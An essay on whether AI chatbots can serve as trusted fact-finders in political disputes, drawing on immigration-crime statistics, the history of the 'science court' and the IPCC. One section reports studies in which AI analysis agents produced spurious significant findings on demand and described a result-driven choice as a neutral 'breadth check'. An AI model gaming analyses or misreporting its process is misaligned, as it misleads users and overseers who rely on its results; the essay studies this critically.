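# Can AI Serve as a Trusted Fact-Finder in Politically Contested Disputes?

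## What a fact-finder in a political dispute has to do

A fact-finder is a person, body or system that states what the evidence shows on a disputed factual question. Juries do this in criminal trials, and commissions of inquiry do it after disasters. Politics has no agreed equivalent, although a "science court" was proposed in 1967. Political opponents often disagree about facts as well as aims, such as where a virus came from or whether a policy worked. These are contested empirical questions, meaning that evidence bears on them and people's answers divide along political lines.

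Many people now put such questions to AI chatbots. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text. On the social network X, users ask the chatbot Grok to rule on other people's posts in the middle of an argument. The chatbot's accuracy alone does not determine whether both sides could have good reason to accept its ruling.

### One dispute, taken apart

The answer to whether immigration raised crime in Sweden depends on which crimes, years, immigrants and comparison the speaker has in mind, though people argue as if there were only one answer.

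Politicians can make different true claims about crime trends among immigrants and natives, depending on which crimes they pick. *Registered offending among persons of native and non-native background* (2021), a report by the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå), a government agency, counted registered crime suspects from 2007 to 2018. The share of people who became suspects fell in every group, immigrants and natives alike, for all crime together, but rose in every group for drug offences. The share suspected of homicide or attempted homicide rose only among people born in Sweden to two foreign-born parents.

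The choice of comparison matters as much. Brå's 2005 study, as The Local recounted in *Why Sweden doesn't keep stats on ethnicity and crime* (2018), found that people born abroad were 2.5 times as likely to be registered as suspects as people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents. But young people everywhere commit more crime, and in its 2021 report Brå attributed a major part of the excess risk among Swedish-born children of two immigrants to age. Raw and age-adjusted figures suit different questions, so neither is more scientific. A reader needs the adjusted figure to judge whether immigrants' children are more inclined to crime than similar Swedes, and the raw one to judge how many offences the group accounts for. All these figures are also for suspects, and recorded crime can differ from crime committed. A German police-academy professor told the broadcaster DW that, according to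 studies, the public is readier to report people it perceives as foreign.

"Immigrants commit more crime" is also a different claim from "immigration raised crime". Shannon (2025), in *Migration and crime*, a research review for Brå, separates the direct effect of offences that migrants commit from the indirect effect on everyone else. For example, foreign-born offenders may have taken over criminal markets that native-born offenders used to run, in which case total crime may not have changed. Studies that compare groups of people measure only the direct effect. To estimate the net effect, researchers have to follow whole areas over time, and Sweden has few good studies of that kind.

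In Germany's dispute over immigration and crime, each side has a figure it can quote. The ifo Institute's *More Foreigners Do Not Increase Germany's Crime Rate* (2025) reported that foreigners make up a larger share of the crime statistics than of the population. It also reported that from 2018 to 2023 a growing share of foreigners in a district was not associated with a higher local crime rate. The institute then went further, calling it untenable to claim that foreigners are more prone to crime than demographically comparable natives. That conclusion looks shaky if it rests on district figures, because a district's crime rate could also stay flat if newcomers offended more and everyone else offended less.

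Once the question is narrow enough, somebody has to choose the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to support a finding. Courts in the English-speaking world require "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones, because they consider jailing an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. The choice changes the answer for Sweden too. Shannon considers it reasonable to conclude that the wave of asylum seekers in the mid-2010s raised crime in European countries that took in many relative to their population. Shannon also reports that the Swedish analyses for 2014–2016 point to more violent crime, but concludes that nobody can yet say what immigration's net effect in Sweden has been over the modern era. A fact-finder using the civil standard might well find that the 2014–2016 arrivals increased violent crime, while one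 using the criminal standard would probably answer "not shown", which one party would take to mean "shown to be false".

No fact-finder can settle the value judgments that remain. Most of the studies of the mid-2010s wave come from Germany, and according to Shannon they show that the victims of the migration-linked rise in violence were foreign nationals, while the number of German victims went down. People still have to judge how heavily that rise should count against giving refuge to people fleeing a civil war. Two people could accept every number above and still vote for opposite parties. Values also affect the earlier choices of comparison and standard of proof, where they are harder to spot because those choices look technical.

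### Advisers and adjudicators

Brå's review is advice, so readers can use it, ignore it or commission another review. An adjudicator is a fact-finder whose finding is meant to settle the question for all parties, including the one that loses. A chatbot's reply starts as advice to one person, but it moves towards adjudication when two people agree beforehand to abide by it, or when a platform hides a post because of it.

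An adjudicator needs legitimacy, the standing to decide. A body has legitimacy in fact when people accept its decisions, and legitimacy in principle when they have good reason to accept them. Either can exist without the other. An adviser needs little of either kind, since nobody has to accept advice. But an adviser that millions consult may end up settling questions nobody asked it to settle.

A source can also be accurate, trusted or deserving of trust without being the other two. An anonymous account that guesses next year's burglary total exactly is accurate, but nobody believed it or had good reason to. A radio host who invents figures for a loyal audience is trusted, but is neither accurate nor deserving of trust. A statistics office may deserve trust because it publishes its methods and admits its mistakes, but still get this year's estimate wrong and have a public that stopped trusting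 it long ago.

Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the fact-finder is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. One way to test this is to ask whether people would trust the system less if it were made worse. A voter who trusts a chatbot because it agrees with her fails this test, since she would trust a worse chatbot just as much if it agreed with her as often. Her level of trust may still happen to match the chatbot's reliability, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for this case by distinguishing appropriate trust from warranted trust. But that match lasts only until the company changes the model. *Formalizing Trust* also ties trust to a particular "contract", a task that the user expects the system to perform. A chatbot may deserve trust for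 summarising Brå's review but not for ruling on the dispute behind it.

### How a chatbot reaches a verdict

The developer first trains the model on a huge body of text and then adjusts its behaviour, partly using people's ratings of its answers. Both stages can bias the model. Fisher, Appel and colleagues note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that such bias is often unintentional, though some people introduce it on purpose. So the people who wrote the text, selected it or rated the answers have all influenced the verdict before anyone asks the question.

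A chatbot's findings can also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator writes and its users usually cannot see. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the same survey data to a set of AI agents, which are LLMs that can write and run their own analysis code, and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. All the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, and their system prompts differed only in a short statement of belief. Agents tended to report that immigration lowers support if their statement was anti-immigration, and that it raises support if their statement was pro-immigration.

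Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reproduced this result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original experiment, but found no effect with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. A stated belief in the prompt may therefore no longer be enough to bias an analysis, but a different kind of prompt still biased the newer models' results. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Chance alone should produce a statistically significant result in about 5% of such tests, but four leading agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, without being told to cheat. The person who words the request can therefore also influence the verdict.

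For many questions the chatbot also searches for documents on which to base its answer, a step called retrieval. On the crime question, the model starts with different evidence if the search finds only ifo's press release than if it finds only Brå's counts of suspects. The company that ranks the search results therefore influences the evidence the model uses, and so does anyone who publishes pages in the hope that a chatbot will find them.

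Last, the model writes the answer, and this involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different days. The answer can be a verdict, a refusal or a survey of views, and Fisher and colleagues find drawbacks in each. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, and setting out all sides evenly can make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. They also argue that full political neutrality is impossible, which is probably right. A fact-finder doesn't need full neutrality, since evidence may favour one party's claim, but it must reach its findings in the same way whichever party they help.

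Reading the chatbot's explanation is a poor way to check this. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent working on immigration and welfare attitudes tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest result. In its log, the agent described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The researchers then reset the agent and ran it again on hundreds of random subsamples of the data. It was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis on subsamples where the result looked strong as it was across all subsamples.

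### Why ability does not settle the matter

One might hope that these weaknesses will pass and that a capable enough AI will simply be right. AI systems are already very capable. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

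People could check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several separate checking programs then accepted the proof. Using several was deliberate, because Lean relies on a small trusted core, the kernel, which can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that powerful AI models got good at finding such bugs during 2026, which led him to build a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. Human experts in Lean and number theory still had to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

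The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the proof in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a few hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof had passed these checks. The statement said that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The checks soon dealt with the doubt about correctness, but they did not address the complaint about responsibility, which is about legitimacy.

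The crime question has no such checker. Even when every step in an analysis is sound, the conclusion can depend on which sound steps the analyst took. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, since they could choose among different measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, from pensions to housing. This is a fair point and a good argument for splitting a question before anyone tries to answer it. But splitting doesn't remove all disagreement. Miao and colleagues fixed in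 advance the exact quantity their agents had to estimate, and the estimates of agents with opposed beliefs still diverged.

Expert review doesn't settle which analysis to report either. Miao and colleagues showed 40 of the agents' analyses, across four topics, to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics. A majority of reviewers found no major error in 31 of them, and those 31 included conclusions on both sides of each question. On immigration and welfare, the agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed an automated review, of which 71% pointed to a negative effect and most of the rest to a positive one. A more capable analyst would find a larger number of defensible analyses, but would still need a reason that both sides accept for reporting one rather than another.

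The nearest thing to a checker is the rerunning procedure of Gunsilius and colleagues. It estimates how much an agent chose its analysis to get a particular result and reduces the reported statistical significance accordingly. In the simulated trials with no real effect, it cut one agent's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. This is a real advance, and it isn't possible with human analysts, who cannot be reset. But the procedure only detects whether an analysis was chosen for its result. It does not help decide whether registered suspects are a good measure of crime, or whether to adjust for age.

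### Five questions for any fact-finder

So a losing side that cannot check the answer has to look at how the fact-finder works. Five questions cover most of what that side would want to know, whether the fact-finder is a committee or a machine.

1. Who appoints it? Brå carried out its review on the government's instructions, which will reassure some Swedes and put off others. With a chatbot, a company chooses the model and each user chooses the chatbot, so the opposing side may have had no say at all.

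2. Who frames the question? Whoever picks the crimes, the years and the comparison has done much of the deciding, and the same goes for whoever sets the standard of proof.

3. How does it test the evidence? The losing side will want to know whether it could see the sources, bring its own and attack the other side's before the finding came out.

4. How does it correct errors? Error correction covers noticing a wrong finding, challenging it, withdrawing it and making the withdrawal known. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that researchers' own views on immigration had influenced their results in the many-teams experiment. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reran the numbers and traced the link to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points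 from four teams. With the error fixed, the link was no longer statistically significant. They could do this because the analysis was there to rerun. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person in a private window, where no critic will see it, and that person may never hear that it was wrong.

5. Who could capture it? Capture means control of a fact-finder's findings by a party with a stake in them, such as an owner, a government or a supplier of sources. It is hard to detect from a record of accuracy, because whoever holds the controls can leave a thousand answers alone and change only the one they care about.

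## The science court, proposed in 1967 and never adopted

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a public fact-finder for politics, with answers to most of these questions. Scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would argue in front of other scientists, who would publish a judgment on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. The press called it the "science court". A White House task force backed it in 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a test, but the full-scale test never took place.

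### From an article to a White House plan

Kantrowitz worried about what he called "mixed decisions", according to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), a history of the proposal. These are decisions about new technology that involve moral and political choices as well as scientific facts, and a government has to make them before scientists agree on those facts. Governments usually turned to advisory committees, but Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and seldom had to account for their advice in public. He wanted three rules instead: separate the scientific part of the decision from the moral and political part, never let the same person be advocate and judge, and publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging.

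The sociologist Allan Mazur had reached nearly the same idea on his own in 1973, after comparing the disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation. In *The Science Court*, a memoir of the episode, Mazur (1993) recalls that hundreds of scientists would sign a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power and hundreds more would sign one in favour. Opposing experts talked past each other, and a layman could not tell which to believe.

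Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force in early 1976, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. The journal *Science* published its interim report that August. The next month, about 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the plan's most famous critic, but according to Mazur she ended up endorsing a trial run.

### How a hearing would have worked

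The court was meant to help officials make decisions when experts disagreed. The task force only sketched how to choose the issue. It suggested that the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research, pay for the first case.

The court would then invite interested groups to submit proposals for arguing each side, and choose among them much as a government agency chooses contractors. The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the subject but had no research of their own at stake. In a dispute over whether power lines harm health, one might be a physiologist who had never worked on electric fields. The task force suggested that the referee, who would keep order, also be a scientist, with a lawyer to advise, so that the scientific community would keep full responsibility for the procedure.

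Before any debate, each side would write down the factual statements its case relied on, and the other side would accept or contest them. Mazur considers this the task force's most important addition, because a list of what both sides accept is useful even if the hearing never happens. The contested statements would go to a public hearing, where each side's manager would have the right to "cross-examine completely the positions taken by his adversary" (task force, quoted in Field (2000), *Pursuing Transparency Through Science Courts*).

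The judges' report would list the statements that nobody contested, the contested ones with a finding on each, and those on which the evidence was too thin for any finding. It could also suggest research to fill the gaps. It would have no legal force and would recommend no policy. In Mazur's example, the judges might say how many cancers a given dose of radiation could cause, but not how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" and promised only a credible technical basis for urgent decisions.

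The law professor James Martin was sympathetic to the plan. *The Proposed "Science Court"* (1977) compares how science and the legal system look for the truth, treats Kantrowitz's model as the best available, suggests refinements and follows a hypothetical case through it. The article also examines the dangers, and Jurs cites it for the risk that a ruling against a minority view could cut off research funding for the scientists who hold it. Despite his sympathy, Martin ended by asking whether the court would be worth it.

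One reason to doubt the proposal was the time and effort a trial-style process could take. Field recalls a trial-style federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript.

### The Minnesota power line

Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. Two electricity cooperatives wanted to run a 400-kilovolt direct-current line from a coal plant in North Dakota to a station just west of Minneapolis. The Minnesota stretch needed 659 towers on the land of 476 owners. Farmers objected to the route, and some said the line would endanger their health. When some counties refused permits, the cooperatives asked the state to choose the route. A state council held hearings, rejected the health claims and allowed construction, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision, as MinnPost recounts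 in *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020).

Rudy Perpich, the new governor, suggested a science court in 1977. According to Jurs, a preliminary grant paid for a mediator to negotiate with both sides, but they never agreed to hold one. The chronology in Schrom and Nelson's *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (1981) helps to explain why. The cooperatives won in the Supreme Court on 30 September 1977 and started building in Minnesota on 1 November. On 15 December the opponents agreed to demand a science court from the governor, but five days later they decided not to support one unless construction stopped. Their newsletter that month, described in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, called for both a moratorium and a science court.

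The two sides also wanted different questions heard. Perpich had offered a hearing on health and safety. In the spring of 1978, according to the magazine *Rain*, more than 6,500 people gathered to demand that the court also consider whether anybody needed the power, and that construction stop while it heard testimony. *Rain* sided with the farmers, so it may have overstated the size of the crowd. The plan went no further. The cooperatives finished the line, and by June 1979 protesters and vandals had damaged about 5,500 of its insulators, mostly by shooting at them.

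In February 1978 Schrom said he no longer believed that the opponents were worried about health, since they did not seem to want the court that would examine the evidence. But it was reasonable for them to insist on a pause, because a finding that the line was dangerous would have done the farmers little good once the towers were standing. Schrom also gave a better reason to doubt that a health hearing would have ended the dispute. He traced the anger to a change of route, which no finding about electric fields would have addressed. Influential people, among them the state's commissioner of agriculture, had asked for the line to go north of an irrigated area called Bonanza Valley, and the farmers who got it instead concluded that if others could refuse the line, so could they.

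Several people who wrote about the episode had a part in it. Banks, who had written the state health department's study of the line, judged the attempt a failure in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980). The physicist Barry Casper, an early critic of the science court, co-wrote an account of the Minnesota attempt in August 1978, while running against Perpich in the Democratic primary alongside the protest leader Alice Tripp. In *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980), Tripp puts their share of the vote at 20%. Still, the demand for a moratorium appears in both the chronology, which comes from a federal audit, and *Rain*, which supported the protest.

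### Small trials, and Mazur's case against judges

Smaller versions took place at universities. Mazur refereed one at Syracuse University on whether the fields around high-voltage lines were hazardous, then a heated question in New York State. The scientists who warned of a hazard, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, gave him a list of their factual claims. He sent it to their opponents, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents generally found the new one much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual issues could be isolated. The two sides had testified at the same official hearings during a three-year controversy but had never before communicated directly about their disagreements.

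Kantrowitz ran other trials at Berkeley and Dartmouth. One examined the health effects of chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a residential area in New York State, and another examined whether the "Star Wars" missile defence could work. Mazur reports that they all went well, but they were closer to seminars than to court trials, and no decision such as whether to build a power line depended on them.

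The opposing experts disagreed about much less than anyone, including themselves, had thought. Some disagreements disappeared once a claim was made less extreme or more specific. A few always remained, all of them questions that nobody could answer with the available data. Mazur concluded, to his own surprise, that the court didn't need judges, because they would only ever report that current knowledge gives no answer. He would keep the referee and the separate lists of agreed and disputed facts, and turn the court into a kind of mediation.

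This doesn't quite follow. "Nobody knows" is a useful finding when one side has been telling the public that the danger is proven, and that side is unlikely to volunteer it. Whether the answer is "nobody knows" also depends on the standard of proof. Field adds that people who benefit from the status quo usually won't negotiate until they risk losing, so the power to declare the evidence inadequate may be critical even if it is rarely used. Ordinary litigation seems to work this way. Field cites an estimate that only about 5% of cases in Ontario go to trial, and many parties discover the weaknesses in their own case only while preparing for one. Mazur's experts may have been so reasonable because they had nothing to lose, and adversaries with more at stake would probably need a judge who could rule if necessary.

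### Why it failed

The simplest explanation for the end of the federal experiment is that it lost political support. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford in January 1977, within days of the endorsement by the 28 leaders. Carter had endorsed the general principle before taking office, but his White House had other priorities and the plan faded without comment. Kantrowitz gave a harsher account. He thought presidential campaigns made promises easily, but elected officials had no interest in an institution that would limit their freedom "to state the scientific facts as they wanted them stated". As the inventor of a rejected proposal, he may have been inclined to blame the government. But Field describes a similar reflex in 1997, when a federal court ruled that an open-meetings law covered the National Academy of Sciences committees that advise agencies, and Congress took only four days to pass a bill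 exempting them.

In every case Mazur experienced, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be prodded into one. This contradicts another common explanation, that the losing side had no reason to take part. A hearing could do little to improve the winners' position and might damage it. Mazur cites similar advice from patent law, that someone with a doubtful patent should prefer a judge who doesn't know the field to an expert arbitrator, who will see how weak the patent is. Minnesota mostly fits this pattern. The opponents were losing and asked for a science court, but they wanted one that could still affect the outcome.

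This is the best-supported explanation, and it also explains much of what happened in Washington, since a government in office is usually on the winning side of its own policies. Ordinary courts avoid the problem because they can require a defendant to appear. Jurs would give science courts the same power by having Congress create a federal court for cases with complex science. That might help with lawsuits, but most political disputes about facts never become lawsuits.

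The critics' favourite objection was that facts and values cannot be separated. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore said that the science court "withered on the vine" largely for this reason. Mazur calls the objection a red herring. He grants that values affect all human discourse to some degree, but says the court had to exclude only the blatant cases in which people's preferred policy determined their facts, and that the trials never had serious trouble doing so. At Love Canal, for example, whether the leaked chemicals made people ill is a separate question from what to do for those people.

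Casper made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that the choice of significant questions was generally not independent of politics. Mazur seems right about answering questions and Casper about choosing them. In Minnesota, the opponents saw that a court hearing only the health question would treat the need for the line as settled. Nobody had to show that the health question was secretly political. But this objection can't explain why the federal test never happened, because the test never got as far as having a question.

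Critics also doubted that anyone could find suitable judges. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that no judge would come without a predisposition. Richard Talbott, writing in a law journal, saw a contradiction in the plan, because anyone competent to understand the dispute would already have firm views about it. Kantrowitz proposed to avoid this problem by taking judges from neighbouring fields. This is a reasonable compromise, but it was never properly tested. Some knowledge is lost, and a physicist may share the habits of physicists in a neighbouring field.

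Kantrowitz had called his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. The journalist Daniel Greenberg introduced "science court" in a mocking article in February 1976, and Kantrowitz later said that accepting the media's term was a mistake. Critics were soon talking about a supreme court of science, and the biologist Barry Commoner saw the proposal as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. Mazur agrees that the name "got us into trouble nearly from the start", but he also credits it with getting the attention of the press. The name can't have been fatal, since the 28 leaders endorsed the test almost a year after it appeared. Nelkin expressed the more serious worry behind the criticism, that people would take the findings as definitive and lose the qualifications, and a different name would not have prevented that.

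Kantrowitz argued that Minnesota had not refuted his idea, because the parties there had only discussed the procedure and never tried it. He said that in a dispute over whether women under 50 should have routine breast X-rays, the mere threat of a science court had been enough to get the disputing experts to meet, and professional societies changed their official recommendation. He also said that a federal energy agency had successfully used a science court to compare designs for fusion reactors. These claims come from the idea's chief promoter, but they fit Banks's conclusion from Minnesota that a science court could help when scientists disagree among themselves about a narrow regulatory matter, but is no longer effective once the public has taken sides. Unfortunately, the disputes that most need a fact-finder are those in which the public has taken sides.

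### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea of a science court in her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021). She keeps the adversarial hearing because it makes scientists publicly expose the weak points in each other's views. She rejects the strict division of facts from values and replaces the scientist judges with a jury of citizens, as she explains in *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (2022), a short piece about the book. She considers the original court elitist and technocratic.

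*Judging the Science*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a case would proceed. It would begin with a public petition on a policy question, such as which climate policy to adopt to meet an emissions target. The petitioners would argue one side and recruit scientists to testify, with some public money. The court's staff would argue the other side and recruit its own scientists. A jury of randomly chosen citizens would hear both sides and make a recommendation, which the government could ignore.

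This solves the problem of the reluctant winner, because the staff argue the opposing case and nobody can stop a hearing by staying away. Petitioners also choose the question, so the Minnesota farmers could have put the need for the line on the agenda themselves. Choosing judges at random is also a good answer to the question of who appoints them. The staff are the weak point, because the side that stayed away may say that they put its case badly. The reviewer, Alexander Stern, expects accusations that the staff chose their experts for political reasons. He also worries that the most extreme and engaged groups could take over the procedure.

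Whether ordinary people can judge the science is less obvious. In Undark's interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, Pamuk agrees that her court would need a public that knows more about science, though jurors wouldn't need doctorates. In the book she cites research on trial juries and similar citizen panels, which she reads as showing that ordinary people handle complex decisions well. Another risk is that people who watch scientists argue will conclude that scientists know nothing. Pamuk answers that open argument also shows what scientists agree on, and that a false show of unity damages trust more when it collapses. Her example is the early US advice against wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials presented it unanimously while scientists were still debating the evidence, which made the reversal in April 2020 harder for the public to believe.

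Pamuk's court may be more democratic than Kantrowitz's, but it is no longer really a fact-finder. Kantrowitz's judges would have said which statements the evidence supported, whereas Pamuk's jurors choose a policy and bring their own political beliefs to the choice. A jury that votes for a strict lockdown may believe that lockdowns save many lives, or that they save a few lives and are worth it anyway, and the public can't tell which from the verdict alone. The verdict therefore would not settle a disagreement about what lockdowns do.

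### If the judge were an AI

Of the science court's problems, cost and delay would shrink the most with an AI. The Minnesota farmers wanted a moratorium because construction of the towers would continue during the hearings. An AI could hear the health evidence in an afternoon, before construction began, and the case about the need for power the next morning. The sides would have less reason to fight over the agenda if each could have its question heard, but they would still fight over which finding the governor should act on.

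An AI judge would face Talbott's contradiction in a different form. An LLM can learn a field's research without having a career in it, so it has no grant or reputation to protect. But its training may still bias it towards the field's majority view. The parties could at least test an AI judge in ways that no professor would accept. They could try it on old disputes whose answers are now known, or give it the same case twice with the order of the speakers reversed. They would still have to agree on a company and a model, which could be as hard as agreeing on a panel.

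An AI could also hold a hearing without anyone's consent. Two willing sides can already arrange one without a government, as a later debate before judges on the origins of COVID-19 showed, and a private tribunal called Objection already has AI judges. Such hearings can go ahead despite a change of president or the lack of a grant. If one side refuses to come, an AI can assemble its case from published work, much as Pamuk's staff would. The winners could then no longer block a hearing by refusing to take part, but they could reject the finding on the grounds that they never agreed to the judge or presented their own evidence. Officials could cite the same grounds for ignoring it.

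If nobody has followed the health of people who live under a power line, no judge, human or AI, can say how living there affects them. A capable AI might find overlooked records or design a study that would settle the question, but the study might still take years. An AI would not reduce the farmers' grievance over Bonanza Valley, which was about who had enough influence to get the line moved.

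## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The science court never sat, largely because the side that was winning a dispute had little reason to take part. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoided that problem by letting governments approve the wording of its main findings. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. It is a consensus body, a standing group of experts that issues agreed statements of what is known. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published studies on the causes and effects of climate change and the ways to limit it, but the panel does no research of its own. It completed its first assessment in 1990 and its sixth in 2023.

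### From nomination to review

Governments and accredited organisations nominate the authors. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, a bureau of climate experts elected by the governments then chooses among them. For the 2013 volume on physical science, Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, along with more than 600 contributing authors.

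Governments care a lot about who gets these places. *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (Mathiesen, 2025) reported that critics had denounced the proposed appointment of an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco as "political capture". A Saudi spokesperson replied that the country worked constructively to ensure rigorous science. One author among hundreds can't dictate a report, but a chapter team may have only a dozen or so members, so a single appointment could matter there.

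A draft goes through three rounds of review: first by experts, then by experts and governments together, then by governments alone, as Templeton and Wilkins (2026) describe in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Scientists can volunteer as reviewers by declaring their expertise, so a critic of the panel doesn't need an invitation. IPCC rules require the authors to take account of the comments, and review editors check that they have. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' written responses. The 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments.

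The authors still decide, so a reviewer can lose every argument, but the reviewer can show others each objection and the authors' answer. AI could help answer the many review comments, though member governments disagree on how authors should use it. At the panel's March 2026 session, according to Templeton and Wilkins, Iraq supported AI because it could save a lot of time, while Russia said authors must not treat it as an authoritative source.

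### What government approval buys, and what it costs

Governments negotiate the report's Summary for Policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on the text. They do not negotiate the full report, which runs to thousands of pages. The authors attend and can object to any wording that contradicts the chapters. Delegates can therefore soften or cut a finding, but they should not be able to insert a false one.

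In return, governments find it harder to dispute the result, because delegates who call a finding propaganda have to explain why their own government approved it. Jessica Templeton told Inside Climate News in *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, "It's vetted by every member country", and said this credibility was very helpful to policymakers.

Approving an IPCC report makes it more embarrassing for a government to reject the findings, but approval isn't binding, and some governments are willing to reject them anyway. In October 2018 the United States joined other governments in approving the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then announced that its acceptance did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later it sided with Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

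Critics say that the summaries lose content when governments approve them. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the 2014 volume on limiting emissions, complained after the approval session that governments had removed most of the summary's material on international cooperation. He suggested renaming it the Summary *by* Policymakers. Governments can also obscure a finding by adding words. The summary of the 2022 volume on the same subject grew substantially as they elaborated and reworded its findings, and the session ran two days over. Other critics think the summaries are exaggerated. The economist Richard Tol withdrew from the team writing one of the 2014 summaries because he thought the draft was too alarmist.

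The complaint about lost content is the more serious one for a political fact-finder. Negotiators have the most reason to fight over findings that affect particular countries, such as which ones emit the most and which policies have worked. So the findings that opponents most need may be the ones removed to reach consensus. Anyone can still find the deleted material in the chapters, but few people will compare them with the summary.

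### Putting numbers on doubt

The panel also avoids choosing a single standard of proof for everybody. It labels many findings with a word from a fixed scale, and each word stands for a range of probability.

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
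| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors sometimes also use "extremely likely", which means a probability of at least 95%. When the evidence doesn't support a number, they instead rate their confidence from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is.

A finding with a stated level of confidence is harder to discredit than a bare verdict, partly because it doesn't go beyond the evidence. In 1995 the panel said only that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It raised that to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it said it was "extremely likely" that humans had caused most of the warming since 1951. In 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". The panel never had to weaken its conclusion.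 If it had announced in 1995 that the matter was proven, critics could have pointed to real gaps in the evidence.

The grade also lets readers apply their own standard of proof. Someone who uses the civil courts' "more likely than not" can accept a finding graded "likely", while someone who wants proof beyond reasonable doubt can decline to act on it, and neither has to say that the panel was wrong. If one such finding turns out to be false, that proves little about the panel's reliability, since up to a third of the findings graded "likely" may be false.

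That last advantage also protects a careless fact-finder. Testing the grades requires collecting many findings and checking whether about the right share came true. This is slow with the IPCC, which has completed six assessments in over three decades. An AI that gave probabilities for thousands of checkable claims could build such a record much faster.

Readers often misunderstand the panel's terms for probability, too. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and say what probability each one conveyed. They tended to read "very likely" as well below 90%, even when they could consult the scale, and their readings varied with their views on climate change. Printing the number next to the term reduces the misunderstanding.

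### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The panel's most famous mistake included a likelihood rating. In the second volume of its 2007 assessment, the panel wrote that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others. Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* quotes the rest of the sentence, which rated the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" as "very high". In the next sentence, the panel contradicted this by writing that the glaciers would probably shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

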